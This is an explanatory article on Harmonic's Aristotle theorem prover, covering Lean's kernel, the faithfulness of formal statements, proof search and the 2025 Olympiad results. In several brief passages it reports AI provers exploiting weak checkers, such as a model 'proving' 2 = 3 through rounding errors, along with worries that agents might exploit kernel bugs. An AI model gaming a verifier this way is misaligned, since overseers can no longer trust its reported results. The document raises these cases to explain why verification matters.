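# Aristotle Agent: Harmonic's "autonomous mathematician"

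## What a machine-checked proof is, and what Harmonic announced

The start-up Harmonic develops Aristotle, an AI system that proves mathematical theorems. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, who is also chief executive of the brokerage Robinhood, founded the company in 2023. In March 2026 Harmonic launched a version named Aristotle Agent and called it the "world's first autonomous mathematician". According to Harmonic, the system can take a problem in plain English, turn it into code, and write a proof that a computer can check, working for up to 24 hours without help.

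The claim has two halves, one about checked proof and one about autonomy. The half about checked proof is much easier to pin down.

### Lean, by way of one small theorem

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating mathematical definitions and theorems and proving the theorems in full detail. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says it is now the most popular tool of its kind among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already proved in Lean, as the main reason to use the language. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can cite this material instead of starting from nothing.

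Take the claim that the sum of two even integers is even. Adapted from a tutorial by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, the Lean version looks like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers, so `m` and `n` are any two integers. The labels `hm` and `hn` name the hypotheses that `m` and `n`, respectively, are even. The conclusion is between the last single colon and `:=`. Everything up to `:=` is the formal statement, the exact claim that needs a proof. The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, where a number is even if it equals r + r for some r of the same kind. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, but the theorem remains unproved.

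A complete version replaces the `sorry`:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Each of the last five lines is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of the proof. The two `obtain` lines use the hypotheses that `m` and `n` are even to get integers s and t with m = s + s and n = t + t. The line `use s + t` supplies s + t as the required half of m + n. The `rw` line substitutes the expressions for `m` and `n` into the remaining equation, and `ring` finishes the algebra.

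The tactics produce a proof term, a fully explicit record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small core program called the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel rejects the faulty term. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the tactics. This would be useful to a company building an AI prover, since a model can guess thousands of times and the kernel rejects every guess that fails.

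Every Lean proof ultimately rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean's manual lists three that matter for ordinary mathematics. `propext` treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Users can also declare their own axioms, which makes it easy to cheat. Someone who declares "every integer is even" as an axiom can prove the theorem above in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. A leftover `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a distant lemma. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that the tick marks the editor puts beside a finished theorem do not reveal a `sorry` in a lemma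 it uses.

### What the kernel guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. This is a far stronger guarantee than a human referee can give, though it still depends on software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs discovered in the kernel and other Lean checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug rather than do the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this unless told to. Lean's developers nevertheless encouraged people to write more independent checkers (there are now 36), and Breitner wrote one, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

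Lean's guide distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The strictest procedure it describes uses a tool called comparator. Someone writes the statement in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel, and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura gives a toy example in which the trusted file requires a number called `large` and a proof that it exceeds 37. The answer 38 passes, and the person who wrote the file must judge whether it is what was wanted.

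The same checks work on very large proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers settled the last three points, but experts in Lean and number theory had to vet the statement by reading it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms.

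### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the original problem. The kernel cannot check this. The small theorem shows how a statement can be unfaithful.

Suppose whoever typed the statement forgot the hypothesis `hn`. It would then claim that an even integer plus any integer is even, which is false, since 2 + 1 = 3. Lean compiles the false statement without an error, but no proof of it exists, so people usually notice the mistake when they try to prove it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives another example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right at a glance, but it omits the condition that the numbers are nonzero. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

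The damage is worse when the slip makes the claim easier. Weaken the assumption that `m` and `n` are integers, and let them be any rational numbers (ℚ):

```
theorem sum_of_evens_wrong (m n : ℚ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The same five tactics work and the kernel accepts the result. But every rational number is now "even", because it is the sum of its two halves, as in 3 = 3/2 + 3/2. The theorem no longer needs its hypotheses and has nothing to do with ordinary even numbers. The list of axioms shows no problem, and comparator would not detect the mistake if the trusted file contained it too. Only a reader who knows what `Even` means for rationals would catch it. Aristotle had a similar problem in late 2025, when it proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 that arose from an omitted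 hypothesis. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) covered the result.

For research mathematics, reading the formal statement can be a lot of work. Buzzard points to a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to express the claim. He also found that of 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. AI systems also make errors when they translate mathematics into Lean. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested them on theorems and proofs with no public Lean version and scored whether the output was semantically correct. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 41.9% on its own and 79.8% with Ganesh's tool. OpenAI's agent, Codex,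 scored 34.1% on its own and 62.4% with the tool.

A misstatement of a very hard theorem will usually be false, so a completed proof is itself evidence that the statement is right. Buzzard makes this argument about a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, where around 5,600 lines of definitions matter and, as far as Buzzard knew, no human had carefully checked all of them. A proof is weaker evidence when the problem becomes easy if a condition is left out, as many short, elementary-sounding problems do.

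The kernel also does not check whether a theorem is new or valuable. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. When Harmonic introduced itself and its first prover, it promised that models capable of formal reasoning would give output "guaranteed to be correct". That is close to true for the formal statement, but it holds for the English problem a user typed in only if the formal statement translates that problem faithfully.

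### Four different tasks

News that an AI "proved a theorem in Lean" can refer to any of four tasks, and the finished file may look much the same for each.

One job is to prove a given formal statement. The system receives a Lean file that ends in `sorry` and has to replace it with a proof. Benchmarks often take this form because the kernel can check the proofs. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, each in English and in Lean. Six experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each statement because such collections are known to omit conditions. A model has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, run code and submit a proof, and it may not declare axioms. People translate the problems into Lean before the model starts, so a high score is no evidence that the model could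 have written a faithful statement itself.

Formalizing a known proof means writing out in Lean an argument that a mathematician has already found. Formalization used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 years of human labour by Hales's count. Autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into Lean, became practical in 2026. In September Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. The proof follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Such work is more than transcription, since papers skip steps and Mathlib lacks many of the concepts that research needs, but the central idea of this proof came from people decades ago.

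Finding a new proof means coming up with an argument that nobody has yet. Erdős problem 1196 had been open for 60 years when a 23-year-old solved it in early 2026 with the help of ChatGPT and Lean. The computing took a little over 80 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation. A new proof can also be written in English without Lean, and someone may or may not formalize it in Lean later.

The remaining job, choosing what to prove, is the furthest from anything the kernel can check. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where AI agents pick their own research directions, run experiments and build up a shared literature without a central coordinator. The agents obtained results new to the literature on five problems. However, they worked towards a shared research goal, and most of the problems came from an existing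 catalogue, so they chose how to approach problems more than which problems to work on.

### Where people enter

The word "autonomous" has no agreed meaning in this field. It becomes testable if one asks, for each result, at which of five steps a person took part:

1. Someone chooses the problem, and so decides that it is open, worthwhile and perhaps within reach of the system.
2. Someone states it formally, or corrects the machine's formal statement.
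3. Someone supplies the proof idea, which may be a whole paper, a sketch, a list of intermediate lemmas or one good hint. If the system finds the idea in published work by itself, no user supplied it, but the idea is still not the machine's own.
4. Someone intervenes during the work, for instance by restarting a failed run or cutting the problem into smaller pieces.
5. Someone judges the result: reads the formal statement, searches for earlier proofs, and decides whether the theorem matters.

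Hales applies something like the fourth step to a Lean proof of the prime number theorem that Math Inc. produced in September 2025. He calls it only a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to give the AI further guidance whenever it got stuck. The Fermat proof shows the third step, since it relies on the 1995 exposition. It also shows the fifth, since Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, and he would make no claims about it until the company lent him a machine large enough to compile it.

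Harmonic's description of Aristotle Agent covers fewer of these steps than its slogan suggests. Harmonic's product page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*, says the system takes a problem in English and will "prove and formalize from scratch", or edits files in a user's existing Lean project. The user chooses the problem, and Harmonic claims that the system then writes the formal statement, finds the proof idea and works for up to 24 hours without interruption. If it does, the result is harder for the user to judge, because they asked a question in English and received an answer to a question in Lean. Someone who can read Lean still has to compare the two questions.

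## 2023 to October 2025: how Aristotle searches for proofs, and its Olympiad result

Harmonic published its first results in 2024, the year after its founding. It tested Aristotle on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from math competitions and from high-school and undergraduate courses. The problems come with formal statements, so the system only had to find proofs. Aristotle scored 63% when it had to write the whole proof in Lean, and 83% when it could pass simple subproblems to outside computer algebra software and trust the answers. A month later Harmonic reported 90%, again with the outside software allowed, so that figure is not a count of complete Lean proofs.

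These scores are hard to compare with those of other provers. MiniF2F originally had 244 validation problems, 244 test problems and no training set. Harmonic pooled them and drew a new random split of 392 training, 48 validation and 48 test problems. This was reasonable, because earlier groups had typically trained on the validation half and Harmonic wanted to measure performance on unseen problems. But its first comparison with earlier provers used only the 48 validation problems, so 63% is 30 problems and 83% is 40. Harmonic also corrected many formal statements, including some that had become trivial or impossible in translation. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu et al., 2025) reported that ByteDance's prover of the same name solved 99.6% of the original test problems.

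Alongside the 90% score, Harmonic published, as a sample, Aristotle's proof for a problem from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students. The prompt contained the problem in English, a complete English proof and the formal statement. Aristotle translated the proof into Lean line by line, so people had supplied both the formal statement and the idea for the proof.

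*Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three parts: a search that builds Lean proofs step by step, a pipeline in which a language model proposes lemmas, and a separate geometry solver.

### Proof search one step at a time

Aristotle starts from a Lean file with one or more `sorry` placeholders and searches for a proof to replace each one. It searches over states. A state is a goal and the hypotheses available for proving it, as Lean displays them partway through a proof. From each state, Aristotle tries actions, which are pieces of Lean code containing one or more tactics, often with a comment in English. Lean runs the code and returns either an error or the states that remain. In the proof above about even integers, `rw [hs, ht]` leaves one new state and `ring` leaves none. A proof by induction leaves two, one for the base case and one for the inductive step.

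Two rules determine when the search has succeeded:

- A state is proved as soon as any one action from it succeeds (an OR condition).
- An action succeeds only when all the states it leaves are proved (an AND condition). If it leaves none, it succeeds at once.

When an action leaves several states, the search can usually work on each one independently. It can't do this with goals that share a metavariable, which is a placeholder in Lean to be filled in later. For example, if the task is to find a number x greater than 3 and less than 5, the two conditions appear as separate goals while x is undecided, but choosing x = 10 to prove the first makes the second false. Aristotle therefore keeps such goals together in one state.

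A large language model suggests the actions. Its prompt contains the current state, the steps that led there and, if one is available, a proof in English. The state already holds everything Lean needs, so the earlier steps are redundant in principle, but Achim and colleagues found that the search looped less often when the prompt included them. Before each action, the model reasons in a hidden chain of thought with a varying budget. That reasoning is not available at later steps, so English comments inside the actions carry the plan forward. Early in training, Harmonic's staff forced the model to write these comments. Later it wrote them nearly everywhere without being forced, which Achim and colleagues take as a sign that they help.

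The same model also serves as the value function, which estimates how promising a state is. The two uses differ only in a marker in the prompt.

A chess program chooses among a few dozen legal moves, but there is no limit to the Lean code one could try at a state. Aristotle therefore samples a limited number of actions and adds more as the search returns to the same state. It also needs a rule for dividing its effort among them. It uses a variant of PUCT, a formula best known from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Achim and colleagues do not print their variant. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, an earlier system that Aristotle builds on, give the standard form. In slightly simplified notation, the search picks the action a with the highest score:

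```
score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the average value returned by earlier visits to the action. P(a) is the prior, the weight the language model gives the action. N(a) counts the visits to this action, N counts the visits to all actions from the state, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have gone well so far. The second favours actions with a high prior that the search has seldom tried. Lample and colleagues also count visits still in progress in the denominator, so that parallel searches do not all follow the same path.

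Aristotle computes the prior by sampling from the model and counting how often each action comes up. Using the probability that the model assigns to an action's exact text would penalize actions that can be written in many equivalent ways, because each version gets only a share of the probability.

After choosing an action, Aristotle's search works on whichever resulting state looks hardest, meaning the one with the lowest estimate after subtracting a margin for uncertainty. All the states need proofs, so time spent on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible. Lample and colleagues instead used a search that follows all the states of a chosen action at once and multiplies their values, as if the chances of proving each were independent. They worried that following one state at a time would neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. Aristotle's margin should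 reduce that risk, because it is wide for a state the search has barely examined, which makes that state look harder.

### A search worked by hand

Take the claim that n² + n is even for every integer n. Suppose that ten samples from the model come down to three different actions:

```
n² + n is even
├─ add (6 samples): use "even + even = even"
│    ├─ n² is even
│    └─ n is even
├─ split (3 samples): treat even n and odd n separately
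│    ├─ n² + n is even, given that n is even
│    └─ n² + n is even, given that n is odd
└─ factor (1 sample): rewrite n² + n as n(n + 1)
     └─ n(n + 1) is even
```

The numbers below are invented. The value function rates "n² is even" at 0.6 and "n is even" at 0.5. Under *split*, it rates the case for even n at 0.9 and the case for odd n at 0.6. It rates the single state under *factor* at 0.4. In this example, each action takes the value of its hardest state, and c is 1. The search has visited each of the three actions once, for a total of three visits, and √3 is about 1.73.

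| Action | Q | P | N(a) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.73 / 2 = 1.02 |
| split | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.73 / 2 = 0.86 |
| factor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.73 / 2 = 0.49 |

The search chooses *add* because the model suggested it twice as often as *split*, even though *split* has the higher value. *Add* is legal, since two even numbers have an even sum, but choosing it is a mistake because it replaces a true goal with two false ones. With a margin of 0.2 on both states, the lower bounds are 0.4 for "n² is even" and 0.3 for "n is even", so the search goes to "n is even".

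Aristotle can quickly detect a false goal. For every state with a single goal, it adds the option of trying to prove the goal's negation. Here the negation is that some integer is not even, and n = 1 proves it, so the state can't be proved. By the AND rule, *add* can never succeed, and the search drops it without doing any more work on "n² is even".

Two actions remain, with one visit each. The score of *split* is now 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.81, against 0.47 for *factor*. Under *split* the odd case looks harder, so the search takes it first. Writing n as 2k + 1 gives n² + n = 4k² + 6k + 2, which is two copies of 2k² + 3k + 1. That action leaves no states, so the odd case is proved. On the next visit *split* has an average value of 0.75 (the mean of 0.6 and 0.9) and a score of 0.92, so the search returns to it for the even case. Writing n as s + s gives two copies of 2s² + s. Both cases are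 now proved, so the original claim is proved without finishing *factor*.

The formula would have corrected the mistake without the disproof, but more slowly. If *add* had averaged 0.5 after two more visits, its score would have fallen to 0.84 and the score of *split* would have risen to 0.94.

### False goals and repeated goals

A disproof can be useful in its own right. Achim and colleagues ran Aristotle on a few chapters of the Lean version of *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. Four exercises were false as written, and Aristotle produced a counterexample to each. In one, students had to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of the set made up of the interval from 1 to 2 and the number 3. But 3 is isolated, because no other point in the set lies within 1/2 of it. Another exercise gave a formula for the derivative of (x − 2)/(x − 1) without excluding x = 1. A third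 had a strict inequality that becomes 0 < 0 at one point.

Aristotle proved all the other exercises it received, and two of the proofs did not need one of the hypotheses. Tao's text has since been corrected on all six points. The four false exercises contained errors of faithfulness, which trying to prove a goal's negation can expose.

In the worked example, factoring and then splitting into cases leads to the state "n(n + 1) is even, given that n is even", and so does splitting first and then factoring. A plain tree search would store this state twice and might prove it twice. Aristotle merges two states if their goals, hypotheses and variable names match, so a proof found along one route counts for both. It also merges actions that have equivalent results.

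After merging, the tree is a graph, which can contain loops. For example, factoring n² + n and then multiplying it out again leads back to the start. Aristotle's final proof must be free of loops. Achim and colleagues do not report how often loops or duplicates occur, but *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives figures for a small open prover with a similar search. In a representative run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path, and at 32% of the states the model sampled the same action more than once.

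When the search ends, Aristotle shortens the proof, writes it out as a self-contained Lean file and runs the whole file through Lean again to look for kernel errors and list the axioms. This last check matters because a search that tries enormous numbers of steps tends to find any flaw in a weaker checker. Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that their step-by-step interface to Lean had accepted. Lample and colleagues built a simple algebra system that at first evaluated numbers approximately, and their model proved in it that 2 = 3 by constructing two expressions so small that the computer rounded both to zero.

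### Lemmas from an informal proof

Step-by-step search struggles when a proof is long and its plan is not visible in any single step. Aristotle's second part supplies the plan. Given a theorem that is already in Lean, it puts a series of requests to a language model:

1. Write an informal proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. Break the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each of which has a very short proof given the ones before.
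3. Translate the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Correct the translations, using the error messages that Lean returns.

The search then tries to prove the lemmas, and afterwards the theorem, using the lemmas it has proved. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and asks for a new list that keeps the proved ones. It includes in the request that the attempt may have failed because the strategy is wrong, or because the strategy is right but its steps are too large for the search. The cycle then repeats with the new list.

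Achim and colleagues describe the process as noisy, with gaps in the informal proofs and errors in the translated lemmas. Only the statement of the main theorem has to be faithful to the original problem, so errors in the lemmas do less harm. A badly translated lemma may be false, in which case the search cannot prove it, or true but useless.

Achim and colleagues trace the general idea to an earlier system called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which also used informal proofs to guide a formal prover.

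### Learning from its own proofs

Harmonic began with a pretrained language model and improved it by expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the current model guides a search for proofs of many theorems, then trains on the proofs the search finds. This training makes the model a better guide, so the next round proves more theorems. The kernel checks each proof, so no person has to grade them.

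After each round, the model learns to suggest better actions by training on the successful proofs, filtered to remove trivial ones. It learns to estimate values better by training on states that the search proved and on nearby states that the search disproved or could not prove after significant effort. Harmonic also gets more examples from each proof by presenting its intermediate states as separate theorems.

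Training Aristotle takes more formal statements than people could write, so Harmonic built a separate system that translates problems into Lean, checks the results and corrects them. Where the data include an informal proof, another automatic check estimates whether the formal proof matches it and discards the formal proof if it doesn't. A mistranslated statement does less harm in training than in an answer to a user, because the model can still learn how to prove things from a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

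Training can also continue while Aristotle works on a single hard problem. The system attempts the problem and its many lemmas, retrains the model on those attempts, and tries again. Achim and colleagues say that before the Olympiad this method solved difficult problems that the original model had not solved with the same search budget, but they do not say how many. They found it especially helpful with unfamiliar definitions, for which Mathlib offers few ready-made theorems. The model then has to build longer arguments out of basic commands, and it can reuse what worked in earlier attempts.

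Some of the theorems Aristotle proved during training were missing from Mathlib. They include Niven's theorem, on angles that are rational in degrees and have a rational sine, and the fact that the eigenvalues of a matrix are the roots of its characteristic polynomial. Alexander Meiburg, one of the paper's contributors, submitted the new Lean proofs of these two known theorems to the library.

### Geometry outside Lean

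Aristotle's geometry solver is built around Yuclid, a program Harmonic has released as open source, and does not use Lean. Yuclid starts from the facts given in a problem and keeps applying rules of geometry until it reaches the conclusion or can derive nothing new. A second component treats known facts about angles and lengths as linear equations and solves them to find more facts. The approach follows Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points or lines to draw when the given figure is not enough.

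Harmonic worked mostly on making Yuclid fast. Before deducing anything, Yuclid checks its rules against a numerical drawing of the figure and keeps only those whose conditions and conclusions hold there. It also saves partly solved equations to resume later. Harmonic says Yuclid is up to 500 times as fast as the first AlphaGeometry. On a standard set of 30 Olympiad problems, without adding anything to the figures, Yuclid solves 17 and runs out of deductions on the other 13. All 30 take a total of about 0.4 seconds on one processor core, excluding the time to make the drawings.

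Yuclid can also reason about squared lengths, which lets it use a general form of the Pythagorean theorem, in which lines AB and CD are perpendicular exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². With an optional law of sines rule, Yuclid solves one more of the 30 problems but runs about ten times slower, so Harmonic leaves the rule off.

### Five of six problems at the 2025 Olympiad

On 28 July 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had performed at gold-medal level on that summer's Olympiad. The contest has six problems, and human contestants in 2025 needed at least as many points as five full solutions earn to win gold. Aristotle solved the first five problems. None of the AI systems that reached gold-medal level solved the sixth, which is about covering a large grid with rectangular tiles.

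Achim and colleagues report in the October paper that Aristotle used a model with more than 200 billion parameters for the Olympiad. Many copies of the lemma pipeline ran in parallel, each sampling different informal proofs, and individual copies went through several rounds of revision. Harmonic also enabled retraining on the problems. The paper does not give the running time, hardware or cost.

People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Achim and colleagues stress that this was the only formalization people did. The statements of the many lemmas came from the system. (Aristotle Agent, by Harmonic's account, writes the main statement as well.)

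Problem 4 best shows what the formal half of the system contributes. Contestants had to find every possible first term of an infinite sequence in which each later term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. If the first term is 72, the next is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. Since 39 + 26 + 13 is also 78, every term after that is 78.

One of Aristotle's informal proofs includes a case in which a term of a sequence is smaller than the one before it. Aristotle wrote that from then on the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that this is possible only if the sequence eventually becomes constant. But a constant sequence is not strictly decreasing, and a single drop does not by itself show that every later term drops too. According to Achim and colleagues, the surrounding text used "decreasing" for three kinds of sequence: those that always fall, those that never rise,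 and those that fall at some point.

A tired referee might miss this, but in Lean the three meanings are three different formulas, and a lemma about one cannot stand in for a lemma about another. While formalizing the argument, Aristotle kept its main idea and filled the gaps. The English comments in the finished Lean file follow the repaired argument, so they also give a corrected informal proof. The example shows that the idea behind a formal proof can come from an incorrect text, but it is a single example chosen by Harmonic and does not show how often such repairs succeed.

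Problem 1 is about lines through grid points in a triangle. Human solvers typically use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides, which is obvious in a picture but awkward in Lean. Aristotle's proof instead used permutations that leave no element in its original place. For problem 5, a game between two players, Aristotle introduced the function f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1) to track the state of play. These auxiliary definitions were not in the formal statement, so they are some of the better evidence that the system was finding ideas as well as filling in details.

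### Were the answers supplied?

Many Olympiad problems require contestants to find a value and prove that it is correct. In Problem 3, for example, they must find the smallest constant c that satisfies a certain inequality. A Lean theorem has to be a definite statement, so whoever formalizes the problem must decide whether to include the answer. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) uses the Lean community's names for the two options. In "easy mode" the statement includes the answer, and the system proves that it is correct. In "hard mode" the system also has to find the answer, as a human contestant does.

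Within two hours of the announcement, Joseph Myers, an Olympiad coordinator who has formalized many of its problems, asked in the Lean forum thread *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025) whether Aristotle had worked in easy mode. Achim replied the next day that a separate system had proposed the answers, which then appeared in the formal statements. The prover received the answers but not the reasoning behind them. Achim had no more to share about how the separate system worked.

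The mathematician Emily Riehl then asked whether the separate system had written the full formal statements or only the answers, and how long each stage had taken. The archived thread contains no reply. According to the October paper, people wrote the statements, and a language model with basic mathematical programming tools generated the candidate answers. The paper does not report how many candidates the model produced for each problem, or whether a person chose among them, which would have been a real help if that person knew the right answer.

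So the prover itself worked in easy mode, but by Harmonic's account no person supplied the answers. Liu and colleagues found that leading language models gave the right answer to more than 80% of a set of university competition problems, while formal provers could prove fewer than 10% of the same problems. This suggests that finding the answer was the easier part for machines, and that a system loses little by having a language model find the answer and a prover prove it. Liu and colleagues built their own open system the same way.

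Myers also raised an objection that bears more directly on Harmonic's claim, in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, that its proofs needed no human checking and were "formally verified down to foundational axioms". The proofs of problems 3 and 4 use a tactic called `native_decide`, which checks a statement by compiling it into a program and running it. Lean accepts the result through an additional axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. The kernel does not repeat the computation, so the proof relies on the whole compiler being correct. Myers considers a proof that depends on this axiom an informal solution until someone reviews it by hand.

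These computations are tiny. Meiburg, who works on Aristotle, counted one use of `native_decide` in problem 3, to check that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. The first of two proofs of problem 4 has four uses and the second has eleven. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed them and thought they were correct, though two relied on the default values that Lean returns after a program error. Achim defended `native_decide` as a powerful tactic and said that Harmonic could switch it off with little loss of performance. Nobody in the thread found a false step, but Harmonic's announcement was still an overstatement, since two of the Lean proofs did not rest on the standard axioms alone and a person did check them.

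Myers applied the same standard to geometry solvers that take some facts from a diagram, as AlphaGeometry does. Aristotle handles geometry, the subject of problem 2, outside Lean. So on the strictest reading, only problems 1 and 5 had complete formal proofs when Harmonic made its announcement.

The thread also shows how loosely companies reported such results in 2025. Myers believed that the Olympiad had been ready to provide official Lean statements but that the AI companies wanted the problems only in English. Achim said there were no official statements because there was no official AI competition. Each company wrote its own Lean statements, so the formal systems did not attempt exactly the same theorems. Myers also asked Harmonic to commit to publishing its failures alongside any future solution to an open problem, but Achim's reply did not address this.

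### Whole proofs and plain English

ByteDance's Seed-Prover attempted the same Olympiad with a different method. Aristotle uses its model to generate the next step and runs Lean at every state. Seed-Prover's model writes an entire Lean proof, then revises it using the errors Lean returns. Chen and colleagues argue that working on single steps is too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. Kripner and Straka describe a drawback of writing a whole proof without feedback, which is that the model has to work out what Lean's state would be after each line.

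Seed-Prover reduces that cost by writing lemmas before the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma separately, so the system knows which parts of a failed attempt are sound and can reuse them elsewhere. It has three settings for problems of different difficulty:

- The light setting revises each attempt 8 to 16 times and takes an hour or two. One problem from the 2022 Olympiad fell within this budget, which is equivalent to at most 256 complete attempts. Without revision the same problem took up to 8,192.
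- The medium setting also runs this process separately on each difficult lemma that a draft uses but does not prove.
- The heavy setting begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as that an unknown function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each of them. After some days it has thousands of proved facts, and it passes a few hundred of the most useful to the medium setting.

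At the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Prover solved four problems by the deadline and problem 1 afterwards. ByteDance Seed therefore claimed a silver-medal score, although Achim and colleagues credit the system with gold. Problems 3 and 4 took three days each. As with Aristotle, people wrote the formal statements, a language model proposed the answers, and a separate program solved the geometry problem. The two companies used much the same setup with quite different provers, and Achim and colleagues take this as evidence that informal planning combined with feedback from Lean matters most.

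OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not use Lean. OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English in two 4.5-hour sessions, like the human contestants. It had no tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model tuned for mathematics. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that this model also kept to the 4.5-hour limit. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that official Olympiad judges reviewed its solutions. It earned 35 of 42 points. Both systems solved five problems.

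The English-language results were a cleaner test of problem-solving, because nobody had to translate the problems and the time limit was the same as for the students. Harmonic's advantage was that its proofs were easier to check. Achim and colleagues argue that verifying a complicated proof in English can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. A few expert graders can check solutions to six Olympiad problems, but they could not check thousands of research-level proofs. If those proofs were written in Lean, people would only have to read the statements, provided the proofs used no extra axioms.

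After the 2025 Olympiad, it remained unclear whether step-by-step search or writing whole proofs works better. Achim and colleagues note that the lead on other benchmarks had passed back and forth between the two for two years. Since then, general language models that write and revise proofs have gained ground. ByteDance moved to an agent, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* reports solving 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. The first Seed-Prover had solved about half. In October 2026, Kripner and Straka described provers built on large language models as extremely strong. In their view, one practical reason is that a company can apply a new general model to Lean without adapting it, whereas a search like Aristotle's needs specially prepared training data and a close connection to Lean before it can run. They consider it an open question whether search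 with a small model can still compete when both approaches get the same amount of computing.

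## October 2025 to February 2026: Aristotle and the Erdős problems

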